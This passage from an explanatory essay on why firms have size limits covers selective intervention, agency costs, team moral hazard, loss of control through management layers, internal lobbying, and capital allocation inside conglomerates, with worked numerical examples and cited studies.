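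Foss thinks the interference was most likely the main cause of the retreat, but he also found serious co-ordination problems. About 70 projects ran at once, nobody tracked how much time employees had committed, and project leaders lost staff to one another midway through projects. Foss thought better project management could have solved this without a reorganization. He may be right, but the co-ordination problems might also have been enough to end the experiment. He relied mainly on earlier accounts of the company, and on interviews with Kolind and a personnel manager in 2000, and he aimed to develop one interpretation rather than test several equally.

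Oticon is also an imperfect test of whether a firm can bind itself, because Kolind and the committee never committed to leaving projects alone. The later organization, though more hierarchical, did commit to this and, by Foss's account, largely kept the commitment. Foss suggests that senior managers who are further from a project know less about it and so are less tempted to overrule it.

Google adopted a policy of "autonomous units" in 2010. In *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, the economist Peter Klein (2010) quotes a report by the technology news site TechCrunch that these units could run like independent start-ups and needed almost no approvals from headquarters. Google would provide legal services, offices and travel arrangements. Insiders doubted that the policy would last. Klein wrote when the policy was new, so his account is evidence that a large firm saw the problem and tried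 to solve it, but not of whether the solution worked.

Individual cases like these can show that interference demoralized people in a particular firm, but not how often promises of autonomy fail, partly because a parent company that leaves a subsidiary alone attracts little attention. Williamson described his own examples as "merely suggestive".

### Other answers to the puzzle

Foss argues that Williamson went too far in calling selective intervention impossible, since firms delegate decisions all the time. Executives can make interference harder for themselves by deliberately staying ignorant of a project's details. They can also announce a policy of restraint, so that breaking it would embarrass them, or buy shares in the company, so that harmful interference would cost them money. Share ownership is a weak safeguard against honest misjudgement. Kolind had invested 25 million kroner of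 his own in Oticon and still intervened, apparently because he believed that he and the committee often knew which projects would succeed.

Other economists accept that the merged firm cannot copy the market but disagree about why. In Grossman and Hart's theory, a merger changes who controls the assets if later bargaining fails. Crémer contrasts this with a 1990 paper by Michael Riordan, in which the important change is who controls a firm's internal management and accounts. In Riordan's paper, the buyer learns more about the supplier's performance after a merger but can also manipulate the measurements. It would do so rather than pay a very large reward, so it cannot credibly offer one. This explanation for the weaker incentives does not depend on neglected machines or forgiving colleagues.

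Crémer finds that in all these theories the owner keeps making decisions after the contract is signed, whereas in older models the owner set the terms and then left the manager to respond. An owner who tells two divisions to act as if they were still separate firms may therefore still not treat them that way.

Economists also disagree about whether merging gives the buyer better information. Grossman and Hart assumed that an owner can audit a separate company in any way it can audit a subsidiary. Williamson replied that employees of the same firm have more reason to help its auditors, while an independent supplier's staff will defend its costs because their jobs depend on its profit. If Grossman and Hart are right, Riordan's explanation is weaker, because it assumes that a merger improves the buyer's information.

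### A limit on size or on incentives

Williamson's argument about owner-managers, like the property-rights theory, does not cover mergers between companies whose managers are already employees. He conceded that this leaves almost the same puzzle: why one firm does not take over all such companies.

He suggested other drawbacks of merger, which he considered more speculative and probably weaker. Promotion may depend less on merit and more on getting along with colleagues in other divisions. Shareholders watch the results of the merged firm as a whole, so a weak division can more easily escape their notice. Managers may also trade favours, or keep buying from an internal supplier that the firm ought to close.

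Even a large incentive loss limits a firm's size only if the loss rises as the firm grows, as the management cost does in Coase's rule. In the worked example, the loss stays at 40 per unit, so the firm should buy every unit that offers a co-ordination gain of more than 40.

Taken this way, the argument explains which activities large firms leave to others and why their internal incentives are weak. Williamson used it to explain why American carmakers sold through independent dealers. A dealer has to judge what each customer's old car is worth, and a salaried salesman would not keep the full gain from a good bargain or bear the full loss from a bad one. Oticon gave up much of its internal market without shrinking, and its revenue rose by 73 percent between 1996 and 1999.

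Some of Williamson's mechanisms could make the loss grow with each added unit. A larger firm has more employees who can object to a colleague's special pay, as Tenneco found, and any one division's performance is harder to judge from the firm's overall results. But Foss's suggestion about hierarchy implies the opposite, because executives at the top of a larger firm may know too little about most projects to be tempted to overrule them. Williamson did not measure how any of these effects change with size.

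## Shirking, monitoring and loss of control through layers of management

Most people in a large firm work for a wage, often under a boss who also works for a wage. Economists use agency theory to study the problems that arise when one person acts for another. The theory matters for firm size because a larger firm usually needs more people to monitor the work and more people to supervise those monitors.

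### What agency costs are

Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one person (the principal) engages another (the agent) to perform a service that involves making some decisions. It defined agency costs as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on guarantees of good behaviour (bonding), and the residual loss, which is the value lost through whatever still goes wrong. Monitoring includes budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as direct observation.

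Suppose a manager left alone would waste 100 a year of the owner's money. An audit costing 20 cuts the waste to 40. If the manager also pays 5 for an outside bookkeeper, the waste falls to 25, and the agency cost is 20 + 5 + 25 = 50. A second audit would cost another 20 and save only 10, so the owner does without it. Jensen and Meckling concluded that a firm can fall short of its greatest possible value and still be efficient, because reducing the waste further would cost more than it saved.

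Jensen and Meckling concentrated on the top of the company. A chief executive who owns a tenth of the shares bears only ten cents of each dollar the company spends on his comfort. But they noted that the problem recurs at every level. The chief executive needs the co-operation of vice presidents and cannot control them perfectly, so they divert some resources to their own ends. Jensen and Meckling thought these lower levels were harder to analyse and left them to others.

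Agency costs don't in themselves favour small firms. Jensen and Meckling pointed out that they arise in contracts with suppliers and customers as well as with employees. A company has to check that its offices are clean whether it employs the cleaners or hires a contractor. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) argues that different activities suit different forms of organization because each form handles conflicts of interest at a different cost. Agency costs limit a firm's size only if the cost per person rises as the firm adds people.

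### A team that shares its output

Joint work is one setting where it does rise. Alchian and Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, pictured two men lifting heavy cargo onto trucks. No one can tell from the weight they load in a day how hard each man lifted, so each can ease off at the other's expense. Alchian and Demsetz proposed a monitor who watches the men, sets their pay and can replace either of them. The monitor keeps whatever is left after paying the team, which gives him a reason to watch carefully.

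Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) examined what happens when nobody can observe individual effort. In a simple version, a team of *n* people produces output equal to the sum of their efforts, and each member bears a cost of *e*²/2 for effort *e*. The marginal cost of effort is *e* and its marginal output is 1, so the efficient effort is 1. Each member would then produce 1 at a cost of 0.5, and the team's surplus would be *n*/2.

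If the members share the output equally, however, each receives only 1/*n* of what his own extra effort produces. He stops at an effort of 1/*n*, and the team achieves only a fraction of the possible surplus:

(1/*n* − 1/(2*n*²)) ÷ (1/2) = (2*n* − 1)/*n*²

That is 75 percent for two people, 19 percent for ten and about 2 percent for a hundred. Ten people produce a total surplus of 0.95, and a hundred produce 0.995. The additional ninety people therefore contribute less than 0.05 between them, although they could have contributed 45. (In this arithmetic everyone would do better working alone. Real teams form because two men can lift a crate that neither could lift by himself.)

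Unequal shares do not solve the problem. A member makes the efficient effort only if he receives everything his last bit of effort adds, and ten people who divide their output cannot each receive the whole of it. Holmström's solution was to bring in an outsider. Suppose the ten members share the output if it reaches 10, and the outsider takes all of it if it falls short. A member who expects the others to work now gets 1 for an effort that costs him 0.5, and nothing if he shirks. Unlike Alchian and Demsetz's monitor, the outsider does not have to watch anyone. According to the lecture notes *Moral Hazard*, creditors who seize a firm's output when it cannot meet its obligations could play this role.

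The scheme is fragile. A member who expects the others to idle will idle too, because he would have to produce all 10 units himself, at a cost of 50, to earn his 1. The outsider also profits if the team fails, so he could pay one member slightly more than 0.5 to do nothing and then collect the 9 units the others had produced.

Bad luck can cause a shortfall even when everyone has worked. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that the outsider's threat does not generally produce efficient effort if members are risk-averse. But risk aversion can also make the outsider unnecessary. Under what Rasmusen called a "massacre" contract, every member but one, chosen at random, is punished after a poor result. The money stays within the team, and fear of being punished can be enough to keep everyone working.

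Even crude information about individuals helps. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that a ranking of members by effort can solve the team problem even when it contains errors. A supervisor then needs to know roughly who worked harder than whom, but not how hard anyone worked. Holmström's 1981 working paper concluded that competition between workers has no value in itself, and that comparing them is useful only for the information it yields. For example, one salesman's bad month looks less like idleness if all his colleagues had a bad month too.

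Large groups are at a disadvantage when the employer has no information about each worker's performance. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, compared the employer's task to a statistical test in which she has to judge from joint output alone whether a poor result reflects shirking or chance. If one person stops working, output might halve in a team of two but fall by only 1 percent in a team of a hundred, a drop that a week of bad weather could hide. They found that small teams can therefore write more efficient incentive contracts.

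A firm of 10,000 people is rarely a single team, though. If the work divides neatly, the firm can split into groups of ten and measure each group's output. The team problem therefore limits the size of a group whose members' contributions cannot be separated, but it limits the size of the whole firm only if the work cannot be divided among smaller groups.

### When the firm can measure only part of the job

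Measuring individual output can create a different distortion. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, considered an employee who divides limited attention among several tasks. If the firm pays more for one task, he moves attention to it from the others.

Suppose a fitter will work eight hours for a fixed wage and does not mind how he divides them between repairing machines and training apprentices. His boss can count the repairs but cannot judge the training. The value of the fitter's day to the firm is the hours he spends on repairs multiplied by the hours he spends on training, so four hours of each gives 16. A bonus for each repair might persuade him to work ten hours, but he would spend them all on repairs and the value would fall to zero.

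Holmström and Milgrom showed that the best contract may pay a fixed wage even if the firm can measure some of a worker's performance. They compared this with the case against paying teachers by their pupils' test results, since such pay can draw effort away from whatever the tests leave out. They also mentioned a geography teacher who passed material from statewide tests to her classes to improve her own rating.

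This suggests another reason for the weak incentives inside large firms. Williamson's division manager neglected his machines because his reward depended on profit but not on wear. A firm may pay a salary to avoid that result. It can also give the tasks it can measure to one employee, who earns a bonus, and the rest to another, who earns a salary.

Multitasking affects both small and large firms. But the owner of a six-person workshop can see whether the fitter is training the apprentices, while the head of a company with 60,000 employees depends on supervisors' reports.

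### Losing a share of output at every layer

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, based a theory of firm size on the loss of control through layers of management. One manager can oversee only a limited number of people, so a growing firm eventually has to add another layer. Williamson assumed that some control is lost at every layer. He drew on psychology experiments in which people passed a message along a chain and information was lost, even though each person believed he had passed on everything important. Control can therefore be lost even when staff are loyal. Slow messages can also cause loss, and subordinates may distort reports for their own benefit. Williamson's formula does not separate these causes.

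An illustration with invented numbers shows how the losses build up. Suppose that every manager has ten subordinates, that everyone earns a wage of 1, and that each production worker would produce 1.5 if no control were lost. The firm keeps a share *r* of its output at each layer of management. With *k* layers there are 10^*k* workers, and the profit is

1.5 × 10^*k* × *r*^*k* − (1 + 10 + … + 10^*k*)

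If *r* is 0.90, a firm with 100 workers and two layers of management produces 150 × 0.81 = 121.5. It pays 100 workers, ten managers and one head, a total of 111, and earns 10.5. With 1,000 workers, it needs a third layer and produces 1,500 × 0.729 = 1,093.5. It pays 1,111 in wages, so it loses 17.5.

| Workers | Layers of management | Wages | Profit, *r* = 0.90 | Profit, *r* = 0.95 | Profit, *r* = 1 |
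|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 | 111 | **10.5** | 24.4 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,111 | −17.5 | 175.1 | 389 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 11,111 | −1,269.5 | 1,106.6 | 3,889 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 111,111 | −22,537.5 | **4,956.1** | 38,889 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 1,111,111 | −313,949.5 | −8,473.2 | 388,889 |

Managers add little to the wage bill, which stays at about 1.11 per production worker however large the firm becomes. But output per worker falls with each added layer. At *r* = 0.95, it is 1.16 with five layers and 1.10 with six, which no longer covers wages, so profit peaks at 100,000 workers. If *r* is 1, each added layer raises profit about tenfold and the firm has no size limit, as in Coase's rule when the cost of management does not rise.

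The most profitable firm size is extremely sensitive to the loss at each layer. Halving that loss, from 10 percent to 5 percent, makes the most profitable firm a thousand times larger. Almost any firm size therefore fits some believable value of *r*, which company accounts do not report. Statistical studies such as *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck 2002) test Williamson's later and broader account of bureaucratic costs. The span of control also matters. If each manager had twenty subordinates instead of ten, the most profitable size at *r* = 0.90 would rise from 100 workers to 8,000.

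A firm cannot widen its spans without limit, because a manager with more subordinates has less time for each. Williamson allowed for this in an extended version of his model, in which the loss at each layer rises with the span. In that version, larger firms have more layers and narrower spans. Mookherjee (2009) warns in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of this literature, that this finding seems to depend on the formula Williamson chose.

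The illustration also supports Williamson's later objection to his own theory, that it assumes headquarters runs everything. At *r* = 0.90, ten separate firms of 100 workers earn a combined 105, while one firm of 1,000 loses 17.5. But a headquarters that bought the ten firms and left them alone would add only its own wage of 1 to costs, leaving a combined profit of 104.

### Supervising the supervisors

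Williamson assumed the control loss without explaining it. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, tried to derive it from shirking and found that shirking need not limit a firm's size. In their model, workers and supervisors are alike, and all would rather idle. A boss divides her time equally among her subordinates and docks the pay of anyone she catches idling. An owner who does all the supervising cannot expand far, because every worker she adds leaves her less time to check the others, but she can instead hire supervisors to check the workers and check only the supervisors herself.

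Suppose one boss can keep ten people working, each of whom produces 1.5 for a wage of 1. The owner draws no wage and makes a profit of 5. She then turns the ten workers into supervisors and gives each of them ten new workers. Output is now 150 and wages are 110, so her profit rises to 40. Another layer raises it to 390. Control does not weaken as layers are added, because each supervisor is as likely to be caught shirking as a worker was in the small firm. A lazy supervisor can do harm only by letting her subordinates idle, and the risk of being caught by her own boss gives her a reason not to.

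According to Mookherjee, profit grows without limit in this model whenever the owner earns more by supervising one layer of workers than by doing the production work herself. In the example, she would earn 5 by supervising and 1.5 by working.

The result changes if employees know when their boss is watching, because they then work only at those times and every hour of work requires an hour of supervision. A hundred people working a full day would need a hundred supervisors, who would need another hundred above them, and the owner at the top would have to put in a hundred people's hours. Calvo and Wellisz concluded that loss of control may limit the firm's size in this case, but that the number of layers does not limit it if employees cannot tell when they are being watched.

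Later models with more realistic supervision mostly reached the same result. Mookherjee describes one by Datta, in which firms judge supervisors by checking their workers' output, and one by Tsumagari, in which supervisors with overlapping responsibilities check one another. In Tsumagari's model, a firm can grow without adding layers. Under plausible assumptions, neither form of supervision limits the firm's size.

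These results assume that supervisors report honestly. Jean Tirole pointed out in 1986 that a supervisor and a worker may collude. A worker whose job turns out to be easy can collect a bonus meant for hard work and pay the supervisor to keep quiet. The firm can reward supervisors for what they report, or reduce the worker's bonus so that there is less to hide. But a supervisor who dislikes risk will want extra pay if her income depends on what she happens to find, and the worker will make less effort for a smaller bonus. Employees may also lobby their superiors, which uses up time even if nobody hides anything.

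Collusion limits firm size in an example Datta sketched, but not in Tsumagari's model. Mookherjee thinks collusion probably helps explain why larger organizations tend to be less productive, though economists still lack a workable model in which it determines firm size.

*Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (Qian, 1994) combines Williamson's approach with Calvo and Wellisz's. In the model, an employee caught shirking loses his whole wage. If a boss with ten subordinates can check only one of them, a worker who gains 1 by shirking has a one-in-ten chance of losing his wage, so the wage must be at least 10 to keep him working. With twenty subordinates it must be at least 20, so giving each boss more subordinates reduces the number of managers but raises the wage each subordinate must be paid.

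Qian also assumed that a firm's revenue depends directly on the effort of every manager in the chain, as well as that of the workers. If everyone either works fully or does nothing, the firm pays for full effort and can still grow without limit. But if full effort is so unpleasant that no wage can secure it, each layer multiplies revenue by less than 1, which limits the firm's size. Managers who all work at 95 percent of full effort, for instance, have the same effect as an *r* of 0.95. Pay and effort are lower at lower levels of Qian's hierarchy. As the hierarchy expands without better technology, the workers at the bottom exert less effort and earn less than before.

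Mookherjee objects that Qian's model assumes the control loss it should explain. If managers only supervise, their effort should matter only through the effort of the people below them. He suggests that managers may also do other things, which the model leaves out. This seems a reasonable defence of Qian's assumption for managers who make plans, because a poor plan at the top can waste diligent work at every level below, but it does not explain why the damage should occur again at each layer.

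### What subordinates know and the boss does not

Even hard-working subordinates can be costly if they know more than their boss. Suppose an owner wants a job done that is worth 200 to her. The foreman knows whether it will cost him 60 or 100, while the owner knows only that the two are equally likely. If she offers 100, the job always gets done and she makes 100. The foreman keeps 40 whenever the cost is low, a gain economists call an information rent. If she offered 60, he would accept only when the cost was low, so she would make 140 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 70. She therefore offers 100.

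Suppose a manager between them hires the foreman and keeps the difference between what the owner pays him and what he pays the foreman. If the owner pays him 100 for a finished job, he will offer the foreman 60 and hope that the cost is low. He will offer 100 only if that earns him at least as much on average as offering 60, so the owner would have to pay him 140. She would then make 60, less than the 70 she can expect if she pays him 60 and accepts that the job will get done only half the time. The firm therefore gives up a job worth 200 whenever it would cost 100. With a second manager in the chain, the owner would have to pay 220 to be sure of getting the job done, which is more than the job is worth.

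McAfee and McMillan (1995), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, developed a general model of this kind, in which the cost of private information rises with the distance in the hierarchy between the person who has it and the person who decides, even though everyone behaves rationally. A hierarchy has to pay rents to function, so a firm with many layers may not survive in a competitive industry, where prices leave little money for rents. In a 1990 version of the paper, they stated directly that the costs of operating the hierarchy limit the size of the firm.

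The owner in the example could avoid the loss with a penalty. If she paid the manager 100 for a finished job and charged him 40 for an unfinished one, a manager who offered the foreman 60 would gain 40 half the time and lose 40 the other half, so on average he would gain nothing by gambling. The penalty works only if the manager can afford it and does not demand extra pay for the risk. Mookherjee regards limits on what a manager can lose as the central assumption in McAfee and McMillan's model.

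Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, gives conditions under which delegation involves no such loss. The manager must be risk-neutral and must sign his contract before he learns his subordinates' costs. The owner must also be able to monitor either what the manager pays them or how much each produces. In the later survey, Mookherjee says that such a result applies better to large, wealthy defence or health-care contractors than to ordinary managers. McAfee and McMillan's limit is therefore more plausible within a firm than along a chain of wealthy suppliers.

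A manager can also do damage by refusing to delegate. Dessein and Holden (2021), in *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents*, model a chain of managers who only sometimes know the best decision and can delegate when they do not. Lower-level managers are responsible for fewer of the firm's activities, so they ignore more of the effects their decisions have on the rest of the firm. But managers who enjoy power may keep decisions they should delegate, and in the model a stronger taste for power leads to fewer layers and smaller firms.

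## Lobbying and politics inside the firm

When one manager decides who gets a promotion, a budget or the credit for a success, subordinates who stand to gain or lose will spend time trying to sway the decision. Economists call such efforts influence activities, and the theory comes mainly from two Stanford economists, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. In *Bargaining Costs, Influence Costs, and the Organization of Economic Activity* (1990), they argued that a firm's distinguishing feature is the authority of its top managers to intervene in decisions lower down, rather than the assets it owns.

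The lobbying explanation covers firms that the property-rights theory has trouble explaining. A law firm or a consultancy owns little of value besides the working relationships among its staff. Milgrom and Roberts objected that Grossman and Hart's theory either doesn't apply to such firms or implies that they could grow without limit. But senior partners in a law firm still decide who becomes a partner and who gets the best clients, so junior lawyers have a strong incentive to lobby them.

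### How influence differs from shirking and bribery

People who lobby their boss may be working hard. A product manager might spend her weekend making slides to prove that last year's success was hers, but the slides do nothing for customers. A supervisor who looks for shirking by checking that everyone is busy would not detect this.

Milgrom and Roberts pointed out that a bribe only moves money from one person to another. The damage comes from distorted decisions, such as giving a contract to a worse supplier, and from the loss of trust. A firm can reduce this damage by putting honest people in charge and giving them a stake in its results. But lobbying creates influence costs even if the boss is honest and sensible, because her subordinates still spend time trying to persuade her. Milgrom and Roberts also counted as influence costs the bad decisions that result from lobbying and the losses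 from measures the firm takes to discourage it.

Employees lobby because they care how decisions turn out. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, attributed this to employment contracts, which usually don't compensate workers for the effects of decisions made after they are hired. Suppose a firm has to send one of its engineers to a remote office. If extra pay exactly made up for the inconvenience, or if engineers could easily find equally good jobs elsewhere, they would have no reason to argue about who should go. Without such pay, and when changing jobs is hard, each engineer has a reason to lobby for sending someone else.

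### Why the boss cannot simply refuse to listen

Milgrom and Roberts assumed that, wherever they can, firms tell their managers to ignore lobbying and punish anyone who tries it. But they thought this was often impossible, because the people who know most about a decision are frequently the ones it affects. For example, a chief executive who wants to know whether a factory needs new machines has to ask the factory's manager, who wants them.

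Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, were concerned that lobbying leads to poorer decisions and diverts attention from productive work. A boss who knows that a manager always asks for 120 when he needs 100 can correct for the bias. This is harder when she cannot tell what he wants or what he knows. Milgrom and Roberts gave the example of the US Congress, which relies on the military for information about military spending. A request for a new aircraft may reflect concern for national security, rivalry between the services or an officer's career ambitions, and Congress cannot separate these motives.

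Promises not to be swayed are also hard to keep. Suppose a boss announces that she will promote whoever does their current job best. By the time the post opens, that work is already done, and she would rather choose the person whose training and credentials suit the new job. Her staff expect this, so they put effort into their credentials that would otherwise go into their work. A headquarters that promises to leave its divisions alone has the same commitment problem.

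### A contest for a promotion

A standard model of contests, usually credited to the economist Gordon Tullock, gives an idea of how much effort lobbying can waste. It is not Milgrom and Roberts's own model, and the numbers here are invented. Several equally good candidates want a post that is worth 4 more to each of them than his present job. Each candidate's chance of getting it equals his share of all the lobbying. If he spends *x* and his rivals together spend *X*, he can expect to gain

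4*x* / (*x* + *X*) − *x*

He will lobby until a little more effort costs as much as it adds to his expected prize, which happens when 4*X* / (*x* + *X*)² = 1. With *n* identical candidates, *X* is (*n* − 1)*x*, so each spends 4(*n* − 1)/*n*² and together they spend 4(*n* − 1)/*n*.

Two rivals therefore spend 1 each, or 2 in total, and ten spend 0.36 each, or 3.6 in total. The lobbying cancels out, since two rivals who spend equally have the same even chance as if neither had lobbied.

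The firm could instead promote whoever has served longest. If letting the boss choose freely improves the decision by 1.5, and lobbying between two candidates wastes 2, the firm and its staff are better off by 0.5 under the seniority rule. With ten candidates, lobbying wastes 3.6 and they are better off by 2.1, though discretion may also be worth more when there are more candidates to choose from. Discretion is worthwhile only if it improves the decision by more than the lobbying wastes.

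Milgrom and Roberts argued that bringing more activities into a firm widens the range of decisions its executives can make, and so should increase influence costs. As with Coase's rule, these costs limit a firm's size only if they also rise per unit. Suppose every unit of a firm has one such post. If only two people in the unit can compete for it, lobbying costs 2 per unit however many units the firm has. If everyone in the firm can compete for every post, the cost per unit rises as the firm grows but never reaches 4, so a firm that gained 5 from each added unit could keep growing. In this model, lobbying limits the size of every firm only if the value of what people can lobby for grows faster than the firm.

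### What the remedies cost

Milgrom advised firms to limit discretion over decisions that matter a great deal to employees but little to the organization. Office space is a plausible example. A firm that assigns offices by length of service loses almost nothing, and lobbying can't change an employee's length of service. Using seniority to fill important posts does more harm, because a less qualified person will sometimes get the job.

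A firm can also restrict access to its decision-makers. If only two of the ten candidates in the example could make their case, lobbying would fall from 3.6 to 2. But the boss would hear nothing from the other eight, one of whom may know something she needs.

Smaller pay differences make lobbying less worthwhile. If the post were worth only 2 more than the candidates' present jobs, two rivals would spend 1 between them on lobbying. A free choice that improved the decision by 1.5 would then be better than the seniority rule. But valued employees may leave for a firm that pays them more, and the promotion becomes a weaker reward for good work.

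In Milgrom and Roberts's 1988 model, an efficiently designed organization curbs lobbying first by restricting who takes part in decisions, or by changing its criteria to favour people who do their present jobs well. It pays people directly to spend their time productively only as a last resort. Favouring good performance also has a drawback, because the best salesman may make a poor sales manager.

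Milgrom and Roberts wrote in 1990 that large Japanese firms combined several of these remedies. Key employees had jobs for life, promotion depended largely on seniority, and people of the same age earned similar pay. Decisions about investment or promotion made little difference to any one employee's income, so firms could consult their staff widely without inviting much lobbying.

Moving the boundary of the firm, for example by selling a unit, is a more drastic remedy. Managers of a loss-making subsidiary have good reason to lobby headquarters for money, since a subsidy would spare them from cutting costs. Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992), in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, showed that the prospect of decline and layoffs creates influence costs in a firm with several units, and that these costs would be smaller or absent in a more specialized firm. This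 helps to explain why firms sell failing units. Once the unit is independent, its managers can no longer ask the other divisions to pay for its losses. But headquarters also loses the ability to move money or people there when that would be worthwhile.

Some universities keep their schools but make each one cover its costs from its own revenue, apart from payments fixed by formula. Milgrom and Roberts observed that professors in such universities still complain that other schools are better off, but have less to gain from complaining because the university cannot easily move money between schools.

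### Lobbying governments and customers

Politics also occurs outside hierarchies, as when firms lobby governments for tariffs or take important customers to lunch. Milgrom and Roberts criticized the economist James Buchanan for presuming that struggles over such gains are wasteful only when government intervention creates them. They argued that any increase in central authority, public or private, invites more lobbying. George Shultz, a former US Secretary of State who had also been president of the engineering company Bechtel, described Washington as "a seething debating society in which the debate never stops" and said it was not like running a company.

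Lobbying affects the size of firms if a merger adds to the authority that people can lobby, which Milgrom and Roberts thought it usually does. A court or a regulator can order a polluting factory to stop work, but it has to justify the order by a rule, and its main threat is a fine on the company. An executive can replace the factory's manager, and can question people informally and raise or cut an individual's pay without citing a rule. After a merger, the head of an older division can urge the executive to make the newly acquired division buy its parts from his own. The new division's head then has to spend time defending his choice of supplier, his staff's pay and his right to promote from within. Milgrom and Roberts suspected that something like this happened after Tenneco bought Houston Oil, and that employees elsewhere in Tenneco coveted the oil explorers' pay.

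Competition restrains similar struggles between a firm and its customers. Milgrom and Roberts illustrated this with a game in which a buyer and a seller can share a dollar if they agree. Each names the amount he wants, and both get nothing if their demands total more than a dollar. Rational players may waste none of the dollar or all of it, depending on what each expects the other to demand. If a second seller joins and the buyer deals with whichever seller demands less, almost every equilibrium avoids waste and the buyer gets the whole dollar.

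Where competition is weak, market trading can waste as much effort as office politics. In 1980, the diamond company De Beers supplied 80 to 85 percent of the world's diamonds. If buyers had been free to haggle over each stone, they would have inspected stones they were never going to cut, and De Beers would have had to study its stones just as closely. Instead, it offered each buyer a box of stones at a fixed price and stopped inviting buyers who refused. This saved effort for much the same reason that a seniority rule reduces lobbying. A merger between trading partners replaces bargaining with lobbying inside the firm, and Milgrom and Roberts thought it worthwhile where bargaining would waste more effort.

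### Friends of the chief executive

Researchers can rarely observe lobbying, but they can check whether managers with personal ties to the chief executive receive more capital. Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets*, studied division heads at large American companies in the S&P 500. They counted a manager as connected to the chief executive if the two had attended the same university, worked together elsewhere or belonged to the same non-profit organization. Connected managers received 9.2 percent more capital, or about $5.3 million a year, than unconnected managers whose divisions were similar in size, performance and apparent investment opportunities. Seniority and a seat on the board made no significant difference.

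Division managers with connections to the chief executive might receive more capital because they are appointed to the divisions that need it most. To test this, Duchin and Sosyura's 2011 draft examined changes of chief executive, when a division manager may gain or lose a connection while keeping the same job. The draft covered 224 companies and 888 divisions from 2000 to 2008. Duchin and Sosyura attributed about a third of the extra capital to the appointment of connected managers to divisions that already received more, and the rest to what happened after the appointment.

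These ties are not influence activities, because managers did not choose their universities in order to lobby a future boss. The result shows that access to the chief executive affects where money goes, but not how much time managers spend seeking access. It also does not show that the problem gets worse in larger firms, because Duchin and Sosyura compared managers with colleagues in the same company.

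A chief executive may also give an old colleague's division extra money because she understands his plans better, or has better grounds for trusting his forecasts, rather than out of favouritism. Duchin and Sosyura found evidence for both explanations. In firms with weak governance, such as those where managers and large institutions owned few shares, connections went with lower firm value and with investment that responded less to a division's opportunities. In firms where information was scarce, connections went with higher value and better investment. Duchin and Sosyura judged scarcity partly by how much stock analysts disagreed about a company's earnings, which is an indirect measure because a chief executive may know her divisions well even when outsiders do not.

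Other studies of American companies also have mixed results. Gaspar and Massa (2011), in *The Role of Commonality between CEO and Divisional Managers*, found that managers connected to the chief executive received more investment, and that this was associated with higher firm value when they ran the divisions with the best opportunities. Jandik and Salikhova (2025), in *Social Connections and Capital Allocation in Multidivisional Firms*, found that investment followed growth opportunities more closely where division heads had stronger ties to one another. Shared information explains this more easily than favours from the chief executive.

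The evidence on careers looks more like favouritism. *Protecting Your Friends*, by Joshua Pierce and colleagues, compared division managers who had ties to the chief executive with those who did not. Connected managers were about 40 percent less likely to leave in ways that suggested they had been pushed out, and about twice as likely to be promoted. Poor results made unconnected managers more likely to leave but had no such effect on connected ones. Pierce and colleagues allowed that chief executives may work better with people they know. A boss who knows a manager well may also have good reason to put less weight on one bad year.

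### Who gets a windfall

Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner (2010) provide the most detailed evidence in *Opening the Black Box*. They obtained five years of internal accounts from one multinational conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees, and compared the planned and actual investment of its 20 business units. They also rated the power of the 43 managers who had run those units. Some ratings were based on a manager's career at the firm and similarity to the chief executive. Others came from a survey, answered by 20 of the 43, that asked, for example, whether they regularly stopped by headquarters to say hello.

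During those years, headquarters sold eight stakes in other companies, raising an average of €938 million in each of the six quarters with a sale. The units had not budgeted for this money. Investment rose by about 40 percent on average in those quarters, and the more powerful managers increased theirs by about 40 percent more than their peers did. Since the unit managers had no say in the sales, their investment plans are unlikely to have caused the windfalls.

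The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), reported that the powerful managers invested too much and that their units later performed worse and were less productive. In this company, at least, the managers' advantage does not seem to have come from better information about good projects.

Power had no detectable effect on the planned budgets, which the units negotiated with senior management through a formal procedure. Approval of spending during the year was quicker and less formal, which left more room for favours. This fits the theory that limiting discretion reduces the rewards of influence, although a modest effect could go unnoticed among 20 units. Units spent less than their approved budgets nearly 85 percent of the time, and Glaser and colleagues concluded that managers had padded their plans despite the formal procedure. When a windfall arrived, a well-connected manager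 could point to the unspent part of his budget and ask to use it.

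## How diversified firms allocate capital and why investors may value them less

Glaser and colleagues studied the accounts of a conglomerate, a firm with divisions in several industries. Its headquarters divided investment funds among the units, as banks and stock markets would have done if the units had been separate companies. Economists call this an internal capital market. A firm has a reason to keep entering new industries if its headquarters invests the money better than outsiders would. Investing it worse limits the firm's scope, or the range of businesses it runs, but not necessarily its size in any one of them.

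Gautier and Heider cite a 1992 count in which 88 percent of the 500 largest public companies in the United States had more than one line of business.

### The case for an internal capital market

Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, argued that headquarters can create value by "winner-picking", which means moving funds from weaker projects to stronger ones. Suppose two companies can each borrow 50, enough for one project. The first company's two projects would return 80 and 70, and the second's would return 55 and 52. Each company carries out its better project, for a combined return of 135. The first company would like to borrow another 50, but lenders depend largely on what managers tell them, and the managers of both companies describe all their projects as excellent.

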